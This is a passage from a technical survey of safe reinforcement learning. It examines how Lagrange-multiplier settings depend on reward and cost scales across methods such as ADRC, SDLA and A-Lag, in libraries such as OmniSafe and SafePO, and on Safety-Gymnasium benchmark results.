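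where k₁ and k₂ are gains that the designer chooses. With r fixed at d, this has the form of a PID controller, with K_P = k₁ + ωk₂, K_D = k₂ + ω and K_I = ωk₁.

Zhang and colleagues therefore describe PID control and plain dual ascent as special cases of ADRC. The formula does cover both, but the method requires k₁ and k₂ to be positive, which excludes plain dual ascent and the PID controller they used as a baseline. Plain dual ascent has K_P = K_D = 0, which requires k₂ = −ω. The baseline had K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01, which corresponds to ω ≈ 0.093 and k₂ ≈ −0.083.

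Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω above which the observer is stable, and estimate this bound during training, so the designer doesn't choose ω. The estimate uses ratios such as the change in the cost's acceleration divided by the change in cost. Multiplying every cost by 10 leaves these ratios the same, so the estimate doesn't depend on the units of cost.

λ itself still depends on the units of both reward and cost, as it does under PID control. The model adds λ directly to the acceleration of cost, as if one unit of λ always had an effect of one. After a change of units, the designer would have to multiply the whole right-hand side by ρ/κ², the same factor as for PID gains. Changing k₁ and k₂ can't fully do this, because ω also appears on its own and the last term has no gain at all. Of the settings that the designer chooses, only the tightening speed, in units of one per update,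 is free of reward and cost.

Zhang and colleagues tested ADRC with four learning algorithms on 12 combinations of robot and task, with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. These are some of the results for PPO, where the violation rate is the share of training episodes over the limit:

| Task | Rule for λ | Violation rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton | dual ascent | 90% | 84 |
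| CarButton | PID | 85% | 69 |
| CarButton | ADRC | 50% | 34 |
| RacecarGoal | dual ascent | 81% | 54 |
| RacecarGoal | PID | 72% | 49 |
| RacecarGoal | ADRC | 47% | 30 |

ADRC did not improve every result. With another algorithm, DDPG, the violation rate on RacecarButton was 85% under ADRC and 76% under dual ascent. ADRC can also leave much of the cost allowance unused. On a hopping robot trained with the algorithm TRPO, average cost was 24 under PID and 12 under ADRC, but average return was also lower under ADRC, at 1,081 compared with 1,448.

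Some of ADRC's improvement may come from larger controller gains rather than a better rule. ADRC used k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.01, the same values as the baseline's K_P and K_D, but all three of its effective gains also depend on ω. One part of the lower bound on ω is (sensitivity estimate − k₁) / k₂. If the sensitivity estimate were 0.2, ω would be at least 10. At ω = 10, K_I would be 100 times the baseline's and K_D about 1,000 times. A PID controller with similarly large gains would have been a fairer comparison.

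An ablation on RacecarGoal suggests that the moving target matters at least as much as the observer. The violation rate was 33% with the full method, 54% without the observer gain and 65% without the moving target, compared with 79% for PID.

The remaining gains also need some tuning. On the same task, the violation rate rose from 20% to 70% as k₁ increased from 0.01 to 1. Every value of k₁ tested did better than PID, but a hundredfold error in k₁ would remove most of the benefit.

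### Solving for λ after each batch

Dual ascent needs a step size because it moves λ only part of the way towards its best value for the current policy. Moving all the way would be worse, because it would set λ to 0 whenever the cost J_C is below the limit d and to its largest permitted value whenever the cost is above it. This happens because, for a fixed policy, the Lagrangian depends on λ only through λ(d − J_C).

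Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this jump with a gradual response. After each batch of episodes, their method, SDLA, picks the λ between 0 and a ceiling that minimises

τ log(average of e^((R − λC)/τ)) + λ(d − c̄) + λ²/(2β)

R and C are the return and cost of each episode, and c̄ is the average cost. A search that cuts the range by a third 15 times finds λ to within about 0.02 when the ceiling is 10. Below the ceiling, the answer satisfies

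λ = β(c̄ + m − d), or zero if this is negative

where m is another average of the episodes' costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return.

The formula adds two averages of cost but subtracts the limit only once, so λ starts to rise while cost is still well below the limit. If every episode has the same cost, λ starts to rise when that cost passes half the limit. With β = 0.1 and a limit of 25, λ is 0 at a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at 20 and 2.5 at 25.

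SDLA has no step size, but β has the same units as one, reward per cost squared. The ceiling is in reward per cost, and τ is in reward. Yu and colleagues used β = 0.1, τ = 1 and a ceiling of 10 on every task. Applied to the example of a cautious policy A and a careless policy B, these settings give the following balance points, where neither λ nor the best policy has a reason to change:

| Change of units | λ* | Cost at balance | Limit | Return, in original units |
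|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8 | 21.5 | 25 | 48.7 |
| rewards × 10 | 18 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| costs and limit × 10 | 0.18 | 125.9 | 250 | 32.7 |

The best feasible return is 55 in each case. With larger rewards, λ reaches only 7.5 when the agent follows B, below the 18 needed to make A competitive, so the agent's cost stays at twice the limit. With larger costs, the agent's cost is only half the limit. Dual ascent with a badly scaled step size can still reach λ* if training lasts long enough, but SDLA with a wrong β can't, because β shifts the equilibrium.

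Yu and colleagues prove that the right value of β is λ*/m, where m is measured at the solution. In the example, this is 1.8/25, or 0.072. Calculating β this way requires already knowing λ*.

Their experiment on a four-legged robot with a speed limit shows how β affects the final cost. If all episodes cost about the same, the equilibrium cost is (d + λ*/β)/2, which approaches half the limit as β grows. With a limit of 25, the measured cost was 19.7 at β = 0.1 and 12.3 with the quadratic term removed, which is equivalent to an infinite β. Return fell only from 3,200 to 3,086, so a poor β did little harm on this robot.

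The effect of τ also changes from task to task. With τ = 1, an episode whose penalised return is 10 points higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight in m. On a robot that earns thousands of points, m can therefore depend on a single episode, while on a game task with returns of 2 or 3 it is close to a plain average. Yu and colleagues tried τ values of 1, 1.5 and 2 on one robot, which is too narrow a range to test how the effect varies between tasks.

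Even so, the same three numbers worked across very different rewards. On HASARD's six game tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, SDLA was the only one of the compared methods whose average cost met the limit in all 18 settings. In each setting, it also had the highest return among the methods that met the limit. It earned about 3 points in one setting and 243 in another. On four of five simulated robots with speed limits, it had the highest return among the PPO-based methods that met the limit.

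λ came near its ceiling of 10 on only one of those robots, the swimmer, in 2.4% of updates. The swimmer had by far the lowest return, about 116, while the others earned between 1,700 and 3,200. If λ multiplied raw costs, the high-return robots would be expected to need the larger values, unless their frontiers were unusually flat. Standardising the reward and cost advantages before combining them, as P3O does, would explain both this result and the success of a single ceiling.

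### A ceiling chosen by a sweep

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, removed reward and cost units from λ and still had to choose its range separately for each environment. Their agent is a transformer that learns from recorded histories of a teacher solving many tasks. Its weights then stay fixed, and it adapts to a new task by reading its own growing history. Their method, A-Lag, adds a multiplier that changes the probability of each action:

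new probability ∝ old probability × e^(−λĉ)

Here ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost divided by the standard deviation of costs in the training data. λ starts at zero and changes after each episode:

λ ← λ + η × (episode cost − budget) / (largest budget used in that environment)

The rule keeps the result between zero and a ceiling, λ_max. Neither formula includes reward. Multiplying all costs and budgets by 10 changes neither ĉ nor the update. λ has no units. At λ = 1, if one action's predicted cost is one standard deviation higher than another's, its probability relative to the other action falls by 63%.

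To set the ceiling, Kwon and colleagues ran the trained agent on training tasks with λ fixed at 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. They chose the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of the return at λ = 0.

| Environment | What the agent does | λ_max |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | searches a grid for a hidden goal | 1 |
| CarGoal | drives a car to a hidden goal | 10 |
| HalfCheetah | runs under a hidden speed limit | 10 |
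| PointGoal | steers a simple robot to a hidden goal | 30 |
| Ant | walks under a hidden speed limit | 30 |

A likely reason for this range, which units can't explain, is that A-Lag normalises by the standard deviation across the whole data set, not across the actions available at each moment. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a given history, the expected predicted cost falls with λ at a rate equal to the variance of ĉ across those available actions. In DarkRoom, one move can put the agent on an obstacle, so predicted costs can differ greatly between actions. A walking robot's speed depends on many earlier actions, so one action may barely change the immediate cost. If two actions differ by only 0.03 standard deviations, λ has to be about 33 to have the effect that λ = 1 has on a difference of one standard deviation.

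The same λ also penalises a violation more heavily where violations are rare in the data. If each violation has a cost of 1 and violations happen on 1% of steps, the standard deviation of the cost is about 0.1, so a violation that is certain to happen has a ĉ of about 10. If violations happen on 25% of steps, its ĉ is only about 2.3.

The step size η equaled λ_max in every environment, so one tuned number set both the range of λ and how fast it changed. Kwon and colleagues chose this rule once, in DarkRoom, after comparing step sizes of 1, 3 and 10 times λ_max. The largest budget is 15 in both DarkRoom and Ant, but an episode that goes 3 over budget raises λ by 0.2 in DarkRoom and by 6 in Ant. Relative to λ_max, λ behaved similarly in every environment, with its average peaking at 25% to 46% of that ceiling.

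The rule for choosing that number uses only return. It limits how much return the agent can lose at a fixed λ, but doesn't check whether the ceiling is high enough to meet the budget. The result is also approximate, because the sweep's values are about a factor of three apart.

Adapting λ gave a modest gain over a fixed value from the same sweep. In DarkRoom, returns were almost identical, and the share of episodes over budget was 18% with the adaptive multiplier and 19% with λ fixed at 0.3. In CarGoal, adapting λ reduced this share from 18.7% to 16.4% but also lowered the success rate from 48.4% to 46.1%. In Ant, adapting λ raised the return but also raised the cost from 3.49 to 4.08.

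A-Lag therefore still needs tuning, but only of one number per environment. The sweep took little compute because λ acts only after the network has been trained, so all eight values could use the same weights. In ordinary Lagrangian training, λ affects the policy from the start, so a sweep over eight ceilings would take eight training runs per environment, and more if each were repeated with different random seeds.

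## What PPO-Lagrangian code normalises

Training code often rescales rewards, costs or advantages before applying λ, a step that a paper's formula may omit. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard baseline in safe reinforcement learning, combines PPO with a learned multiplier, λ. One library's version divides reward advantages by their standard deviation but leaves cost advantages at their original size. Changing the units of reward therefore does not change the effect of λ, but the weight on cost relative to reward can change during training even while λ stays the same.

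### Safety Gym and the choice of a limit

PPO-Lagrangian was one of the baselines in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019. In each task, a robot (a simple point robot, a two-wheeled car or the four-legged Doggo) must reach a place, press a button or push a box. Eighteen of the tasks include things to avoid, such as hazardous areas and fragile objects. The cost is 1 on each step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 on every other step.

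OpenAI's *Safety Gym* announcement (2019) argues that designers should pick outcomes and let algorithms find the trade-offs. Its example is a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may drive recklessly and accept the fines. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and have training raise the fine until the car meets that rate.

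Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two further reasons. A designer can't work out before training which coefficient will produce the desired level of safety, and a coefficient that eventually gives a safe policy may still allow too many accidents during training. They also answer the objection that constraints only move the problem to the cost function, which someone still has to write and may get wrong. They argue that a rule such as "do not strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, so it should transfer between tasks better than a reward does.

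The argument holds up well for scale. A limit is in units of cost alone, so a designer can change the reward without revising the limit. But, as with RCPO, the designer still has to set a starting value and a step size for λ.

Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps. They divided each algorithm's results by those of unconstrained PPO and averaged over the 18 tasks, with three runs per task:

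| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the excess cost but lost about three quarters of the return, and on the Doggo tasks it got no return. CPO kept more of its return but stayed well over the limit, which contradicted the 2017 comparison in which CPO had performed better. Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results don't show the best any of them could do.

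Safety Gym tests the effect of cost scale only weakly. All 18 tasks have the same binary cost, and the experiments used one episode length and one limit. The units of cost therefore stay the same when a step size tuned on one of these tasks is used on another.

### How the code treats advantages

In each round, PPO-Lagrangian collects a batch of episodes and estimates a reward advantage, A_R, and a cost advantage, A_C, for every action. It then makes actions with a high A_R − λA_C more likely, and adjusts λ.

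Ray and colleagues built their PPO on Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library. Spinning Up's *spinup.algos.ppo.ppo* standardises advantages, as P3O does. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a summary of the code OpenAI released with the benchmark, lists reward normalisation among the common PPO features the code omits.

Ordinary PPO has no costs, so an implementer has to decide how to treat the cost advantages. OmniSafe has a separate switch for each signal. With both on, the code computes:

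- for reward, (A_R − batch mean) / (standard deviation + 10⁻⁸)
- for cost, A_C − batch mean

The cost line does not divide by the standard deviation. This is easy to miss because the switch is named `standardized_adv_c` and the comment above the code describes standardising reward advantages and applying the same trick to cost. A user who relied on the comment would expect λ to multiply a quantity with a standard deviation of 1. The library's paper, *OmniSafe* (2023), describes tests in Safety Gym and on MuJoCo robots with speed limits to confirm that its algorithms match the original papers' results. Those tests give little evidence about other cost scales, at least in Safety Gym, where the cost is always 0 or 1.

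Dividing by the standard deviation affects the trade-off between reward and cost, but subtracting the mean hardly does. An advantage is already relative to the policy's average, so its true mean is zero, and the subtraction only removes errors from the critic and from sampling.

### What a coded λ is worth

Let σ_R be the standard deviation of the reward advantages in a batch. Leaving out the means, the policy update uses

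A_R/σ_R − λA_C = (1/σ_R)(A_R − λσ_R A_C)

The factor 1/σ_R applies to every action in the batch, so it doesn't affect how reward and cost compare. In original units, the weight on cost is λσ_R. If σ_R is 2, a λ of 0.9 in the code gives a penalty of 1.8. If σ_R later falls to 0.5, the same λ gives a penalty of 0.45, and λ has to rise to 3.6 to bring the penalty back to 1.8.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 also multiplies σ_R by 10, so the same coded λ still works. Dividing by σ_R therefore corrects for reward scale, as the gradient balancing of Stooke and colleagues does. It doesn't correct for cost scale, so if costs grow tenfold, the coded λ has to be ten times smaller.

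The two-policy example shows how far σ_R can move within one task. Suppose the agent makes a single decision per episode: A, with return 10 and cost 0, or B, with return 100 and cost 50. If it picks B with probability p, σ_R is 90√(p(1 − p)) and the standard deviation of the cost advantages, σ_C, is 50√(p(1 − p)). These are the coded values of λ at which A and B tie:

| Share of B | σ_R | λ, reward standardised | λ, both standardised |
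|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 20% | 36 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.2 | 1 |

In the original units, λ* is 1.8 in every row. When the code standardises only the reward, the required λ grows fivefold as the share of episodes in which the agent chooses B falls from 50% to 1%.

A fixed coded λ can then lead to different policies from different starting points. With a coded λ of 0.05, the effective penalty is above 1.8 whenever the share of B is between 20% and 80%. An agent that starts in that range picks B less and less often until it reaches 20%, where its cost return is 10. An agent that starts by picking B 90% of the time picks it more and more often until it always picks B, where its cost return is 50. With raw advantages, any fixed λ above 1.8 would have led both agents to always pick A.

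Standardising both signals keeps the tie at 1 here only because one decision determines both reward and cost. In most tasks, some of the spread in reward advantages comes from actions that have no effect on cost, so the ratio σ_R/σ_C differs from λ* and can also drift.

Estimation error also affects σ_R, because the code computes it from estimated advantages. If the true advantages have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3, σ_R is √10, or about 3.2. If a better critic reduces the errors' standard deviation to 1, σ_R falls to about 1.4. The penalty in original units then drops by 55%, even though the policy and λ haven't changed.

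A learned λ can compensate for slow drift in σ_R, but the largest penalty that a fixed ceiling on λ allows still changes with σ_R. A ceiling of 2 on the coded λ allows a penalty of up to 4 when σ_R is 2, but only 1 when σ_R is 0.5. Because the penalty depends on σ_R, readers can't compare a published λ curve with the slope of the return–cost frontier, or with λ from a program that uses raw advantages, unless they know σ_R.

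### Which optimiser moves λ

OmniSafe's *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation gives the usual dual ascent rule. The rule describes the update exactly only when the optimiser takes plain gradient steps, but the optimiser is a setting. The multiplier's starting value and step size are also settings, listed without defaults, and its optional ceiling is off by default.

SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, fixes these choices in its *Lagrangian Methods*. The cost limit is 25 and λ starts at 0.001. The Adam optimiser updates λ once per epoch with a step size of 0.035. The policy update divides A_R − λA_C by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues' update does.

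Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. Each update is the step size times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. For λ, the gradient is the excess cost. If all costs and the limit grow tenfold, the numerator and denominator do too, so λ moves by the same amount.

If the cost stays over the limit by a constant amount, λ therefore rises by 0.035 per update, whether that amount is 1 or 100. It passes 1.8 after 52 updates and 18 after 515. Ray and colleagues trained their point and car robots for ten million steps in batches of 30,000, or 333 updates. At SafePO's step size, λ would reach only about 11.7 in that many updates.

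Adam keeps the steps in λ the same size when costs are rescaled, but the required λ still depends on the units of cost. If costs and the limit grow tenfold, the required λ falls from 1.8 to 0.18. A step of 0.035 then goes from 2% of the required value to 19%, so λ is more likely to overshoot. To compensate, the designer has to divide the step size by 10, whereas plain dual ascent would require dividing it by 100.

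For rewards multiplied by ρ, and costs and the limit multiplied by κ, the step size has to change by these factors:

| Advantages that the code standardises | Plain dual ascent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| neither | ρ/κ² | ρ/κ |
| reward only | 1/κ² | 1/κ |
| both | 1/κ | 1 |

The starting value of λ and any ceiling on it follow the Adam column, because an Adam step has the same units as λ. In the last cell, neither the policy update nor the λ update depends on the units of reward or cost, so changing those units could affect training only through the critics.

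Adam has its own drawback, because its running averages still include old violations after the cost has fallen. Suppose the cost is 100 over the limit for 50 updates, which raises λ to about 1.75, and then drops to 10 below the limit and stays there. With Adam's usual averaging settings, the average excess takes another 22 updates to turn negative, and λ rises by about 0.25 more during that time. Plain dual ascent would begin lowering λ at once. When λ starts to fall under Adam, it falls slowly, because the large early violations remain in the denominator of Adam's update.

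In OmniSafe, switching from Adam to a PID controller changes how the settings for updating λ must scale with the units of cost. The PID code computes λ directly from the cost error and the three gains, without an optimiser. (The documentation gives a different formula, which multiplies the three terms by a learning rate and adds them to the old λ.) If reward advantages are standardised, changing costs from fractions to percentages requires an Adam step size 100 times smaller, but PID gains 10,000 times smaller.

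FSRL, a third library, sets its PPO-Lagrangian gains to 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 by default, with advantage normalisation switched on. These gains are a sensible starting point only in code that normalises the same quantities and measures costs in similar units.

### Scaling rewards or critic targets

Programs can also normalise at an earlier stage. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists running reward scaling, a common method in PPO programs. The program keeps a discounted running sum of rewards, tracks the standard deviation s of that sum, and divides each new reward by s.

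Scaling the reward changes the trade-off if the program does it before subtracting λ times the raw cost. With s at 20, a coded λ of 0.09 then acts as a penalty of 1.8 on the unscaled reward. A method with a single critic, such as RCPO, could instead subtract the penalty first and scale the result, which shrinks reward and cost by the same factor and leaves the trade-off unchanged.

Standardising the reward advantages later cancels the earlier scaling. Rewards divided by s give advantages divided by s, whose standard deviation is σ_R/s, and dividing one by the other leaves A_R/σ_R. With σ_R in original units throughout, the possibilities are:

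| What the program scales | Penalty in original units |
|---|---|
| nothing | λ |
| rewards, by s | λs |
| rewards by s, then reward advantages | λσ_R |
| reward advantages | λσ_R |
| reward and cost advantages, separately | λσ_R/σ_C |
| the combined advantage, A_R − λA_C | λ |
| critic targets, with predictions converted back | λ |

The last row covers methods that help the critic without changing the trade-off. A single step size rarely suits both targets near 1 and targets in the thousands. PopArt therefore keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the targets and trains the critic on standardised values. When the mean or standard deviation changes, PopArt adjusts the network's last layer to keep predictions the same in the original units. For example, an output of 0.5 means 110 when the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. If the mean becomes 150 and the standard deviation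 50, the adjusted layer outputs −0.8, which still means 110.

PopArt has no direct effect on λ if the program converts value predictions back to their original scale before computing advantages. If the program instead computes advantages from the standardised values and doesn't rescale them, it divides the reward and cost signals each by the spread of its own returns, which changes the trade-off between the two.

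SafeDreamer, a safe reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its environment, compresses its targets with symlog, a function that replaces a number x with ln(1 + |x|) and keeps the sign of x. A return of 10 becomes 2.4, and a return of 1,000 becomes 6.9. Unlike PopArt, symlog has no running statistics that can drift. The inverse function converts predictions back to the original scale, so λ again weighs costs against rewards in their original units.

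Compression can bias the estimates, though, which matters for costs that are rare and large. Suppose an action leads to a cost return of 50 half the time and 0 otherwise. A critic trained by least squares on symlog targets learns the average of ln 51 and 0, which is about 1.97. This converts back to a cost of about 6.1, but the true average is 25. If the reward estimates have no similar bias, the agent treats the risk as about a quarter of its real size. A critic can avoid this by predicting a distribution of returns and averaging only after converting back.

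### Dividing by the advantage or by the value

In an experiment from November 2026, *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of normalising the policy's objective. The agents learn from recorded data, without further interaction and without safety costs. The policy has to balance choosing actions that the critic rates highly against staying close to the recorded actions. A coefficient, α, sets the weight on staying close. As with λ, a suitable value depends on scale, in this case the scale of the critic's ratings.

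An earlier method, TD3+BC, divides those ratings by the mean absolute value of Q, the return that the critic predicts for an action. Park and colleagues divide instead by the mean absolute advantage, which is Q minus the predicted return V of the state. Multiplying the rewards by a constant affects neither method. In tasks that never end, adding a constant to every reward affects TD3+BC's scaling but not Park and colleagues'.

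For example, suppose that the predicted returns of different actions differ by about 1 point in two tasks, but are near 10 in one task and near 1,000 in the other. Dividing by the value shrinks the differences to 0.1 and 0.001, so a single α would give imitation 100 times more relative weight in the second task. Dividing by the advantage keeps the differences near 1 in both. For the same reason, the typical size of the return is a poor guide for choosing a penalty coefficient.

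When Park and colleagues divided by the advantage, using the same critic, the best average score for a single α rose from 29.5 to 49.3, and the useful values of α lay in a narrower range. Their experiments used imitation in place of cost, so the result supports normalising by advantages in general but doesn't test whether an agent would meet a cost limit. Even with the better normalisation, they selected α separately for each environment.

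## Eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 2,480 training runs

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, October 2025) measured how return and cost depend on λ in four navigation tasks. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, added four robots with speed limits, and a second cost limit for every task.

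Every run in the revised study used β, a factor that scales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In the PID Lagrangian experiment, this correction made training almost independent of reward scale. The best fixed λ still ranged from 0.73 to 4.33 across the eight tasks at the same cost limit. Across both cost limits, it ranged from 0.07 to 7.95.

### The tasks and the sweep

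The tasks belong to a successor of Safety Gym that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, describe. In the navigation tasks, a simple point robot has to:

- move around a circle without crossing the walls (Circle)
- visit a series of goals (Goal)
- press whichever button is highlighted (Button)
- push a box to a series of goals (Push)

In the velocity tasks, the robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant earn reward for moving forward and incur cost for going too fast.

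A unit of cost means different things in these tasks. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes a cost of 1 for each step over the speed limit in velocity tasks, 1 for touching a wall in Circle, and an amount proportional to how far the robot enters a hazard in Goal. Navigation returns were in the tens or lower, with costs up to about 200. Velocity returns were in the thousands, with costs up to about 1,000, the number of steps in a full episode.

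Spoor and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian in the OmniSafe library with 25 fixed values of λ from 0.1 to 10, each about 21% larger than the last. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they repeated each setting with ten random seeds. To find λ* for a given limit, they smoothed the curve of average cost against λ and took the value where it crossed the limit. They then compared training at a fixed λ* with training under two rules that adjust λ during the run.

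The sweep took 2,000 runs and the comparison took 480. At about 23 processor-core hours per run, the whole study would have occupied a 16-core machine for 148 days, so this is hardly a practical way for a designer to find λ for a new task.

### Three shapes of frontier

Plotting average return against average cost for all 25 values of λ gives a measured return–cost frontier for each task. Three of them show how much the shape can differ:

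| Task | Shape of the measured frontier |
|---|---|
| Circle | steep up to a cost of about 20, then nearly flat |
| Button | roughly the same slope throughout |
| Hopper | steep up to about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, then steep again |

On Circle, tightening the cost limit from 150 to 100 reduces return only a little, but tightening it from 20 to 10 reduces it a lot. On Button, each unit of cost is worth about the same amount of return at any limit.

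Hopper's curve sags below the straight line between two of its points. A true frontier can't do this, because mixing the two policies would reach any point on that line. The curve must therefore show the policies PPO found, which were not always the best available. Averaging over seeds may have contributed to the sag, because the average of a cautious run and a fast run usually lies below the frontier.

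A smaller test suggests that these curves also depend on the learning algorithm, not just the task. Spoor and colleagues trained soft actor-critic on Circle with 15 values of λ and five seeds. The resulting curve differed from PPO's, and PPO had the better trade-off.

### Steepness and restrictiveness

Spoor and colleagues measure how restrictive a limit is by the slope of the frontier, which works within one task. They find that frontiers are generally steeper for velocity tasks than for navigation tasks, and attribute this to the different scales of return and cost. They conclude that the velocity tasks are more restrictive.

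Multiplying every reward by 10 makes a frontier ten times steeper without changing how hard the task is to do safely, so steepness alone doesn't show which tasks are harder to do safely. Comparing tasks requires a unitless measure, such as the share of return lost under a tighter cost limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) has figures that allow this comparison. Its main subject is learning costs from human preferences, but it also trained ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on the true costs, at two limits for each of several tasks:

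| Task | Limits | Return at each limit | Return per unit of cost | Share lost at the tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 and 20 | 2,619 and 2,803 | 11.5 | 7% |
| Walker2d | 5 and 20 | 3,057 and 3,075 | 1.2 | 1% |
| Push | 20 and 35 | 1.81 and 4.77 | 0.18 | 62% |
| Button | 20 and 40 | 2.62 and 8.96 | 0.32 | 71% |

In these results, cost limits are more restrictive on the navigation tasks than on the others. Halving the limit reduces Button's return by 71%, while cutting it to a quarter reduces HalfCheetah's by only 7%, even though HalfCheetah's frontier is about 36 times as steep as Button's.

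### How λ* changes with the limit

The optimal multiplier depends on the limit as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues used these values of λ*:

| Task | Limit 10 | Limit 25 | Limit 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Goal | 4.67 | 2.31 | – |
| Button | 7.95 | 4.33 | – |
| Push | 2.24 | 0.73 | – |
| Hopper | – | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | – | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | – | 1.70 | 0.79 |
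| Ant | – | 1.28 | 0.61 |

A tighter limit needed a larger λ on every task. The increase was about a third on Circle, roughly twofold on five other tasks, threefold on Push, and sixteenfold on Hopper. Hopper's 0.07 is less reliable than the other values because it was extrapolated below the smallest value in the sweep.

A designer who tuned λ on Push at a limit of 25 and then lowered the limit to 10 would therefore start with a third of the λ needed. Rescaling rewards or costs cannot correct for this, because their scale has not changed.

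### Why λ* varied despite gradient balancing

If β used exact gradients, every entry in the table would be 1. At a limit of 25, five of the eight entries are between 0.7 and 1.3, so the prediction is close for most tasks. But Goal and Button need much more than 1, and Hopper at 400 needs much less.

Balancing seems to have removed most of the difference in scale. Judging by the slopes above, HalfCheetah would need an ordinary penalty coefficient about 36 times Button's, but with β, its λ* at a limit of 25 was less than half of Button's. Push and Button have similar slopes but needed balanced multipliers that differed almost sixfold. The ratios are rough because the slopes come from another set of experiments at somewhat different limits, but that alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

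Noise in the gradients can explain part of the remaining variation. When noise dominates both gradients, β stays roughly constant within a task, and a fixed λ acts as an ordinary penalty of λβ. The λ needed is then the slope of the frontier divided by β. If the frontier flattens as cost rises, as Circle's does, a tighter limit requires a larger λ, as the study found. λ* can also differ between tasks, because the ratio of reward noise to cost noise need not match the frontier's slope.

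Button fits this account less well. Its frontier is almost straight, so if β were constant, λ* should be the same at both limits. The measured λ* nearly doubled, from 4.33 to 7.95, so β must have fallen by almost half as the agent became more cautious, possibly because the reward signal was disappearing. In the dual-ascent runs, return was 92% lower at a limit of 10 than at a limit of 25 (0.47 compared with 5.59), and cost was 71% lower. If the gradients shrank in similar proportions, the reward gradient became shorter relative to the cost gradient, which lowered β.

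A falling β would also explain how an agent trained with a fixed λ could settle partway along a straight frontier. An ordinary penalty would push the agent to one end or the other. But if β rises with cost, an agent that drifts towards higher cost receives a larger penalty, which pushes it back.

The velocity tasks look more like the case of exact gradients, in which any λ above 1 drives cost to its minimum. At a cost limit of 25, the chosen multipliers were all between 1.1 and 1.7, and the average costs were well below the limit, at 6.31 on Hopper, 2.96 on Walker2d, 4.82 on HalfCheetah and 0.52 on Ant.

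Spoor and colleagues attribute small departures from the measured frontier to smoothing. Smoothing would also explain why the chosen λ missed the limit so badly. If cost is 500 at one value of λ and 3 at the next, a smooth curve through both points crosses 25 somewhere between them, even when no value of λ produces a cost near 25.

HalfCheetah at a limit of 400 provides more evidence of such a jump. With λ fixed at 0.79, its average cost was 284 and the standard deviation across seeds was 428. An episode's cost can't exceed 1,000, so with an average of 284 the standard deviation could be at most about 451 (or 475 with the usual correction for ten samples). A spread this close to the maximum means most runs were near one extreme or the other. Three runs that sped almost all the time and seven that hardly sped at all would give about the same figures.

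The frontier's shape matters, but its slope can't explain all of the variation, and the way β changes during training probably matters too. In Hopper, for example, the frontier is steeper at 400 than in the middle, which would call for a larger ordinary penalty there, yet the λ chosen for 400 was the smallest in the study. The study can't separate these effects because every model used the same kind of balancing. A matching sweep without β, or one that estimated β from much larger batches, could separate them.

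### Fixed, dual-ascent and PID multipliers compared

For each task and limit, Spoor and colleagues compared λ fixed at λ* with dual ascent and with the PID rule. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and named the method with the highest return among those that met the limit. Here are eight of the 16 comparisons, with return before the slash and cost after it:

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Dual ascent | PID |
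|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.16 / 4.75 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |
| Goal, 10 | 5.80 / 8.49 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.80 / 25.48 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| Button, 25 | 3.79 / 14.11 | 5.59 / 26.73 | 5.41 / 24.85 |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669 / 2.96 | 3,128 / 22.64 | 3,132 / 29.82 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602 / 0.52 | 3,387 / 27.75 | 3,332 / 18.60 |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 |
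| HalfCheetah, 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 |

Of the 16 comparisons, dual ascent was best in seven, PID in six and fixed λ* in two. In the remaining one, Goal at a limit of 25, every method exceeded the limit. Average cost exceeded the limit in four comparisons for dual ascent and in seven each for PID and fixed λ*.

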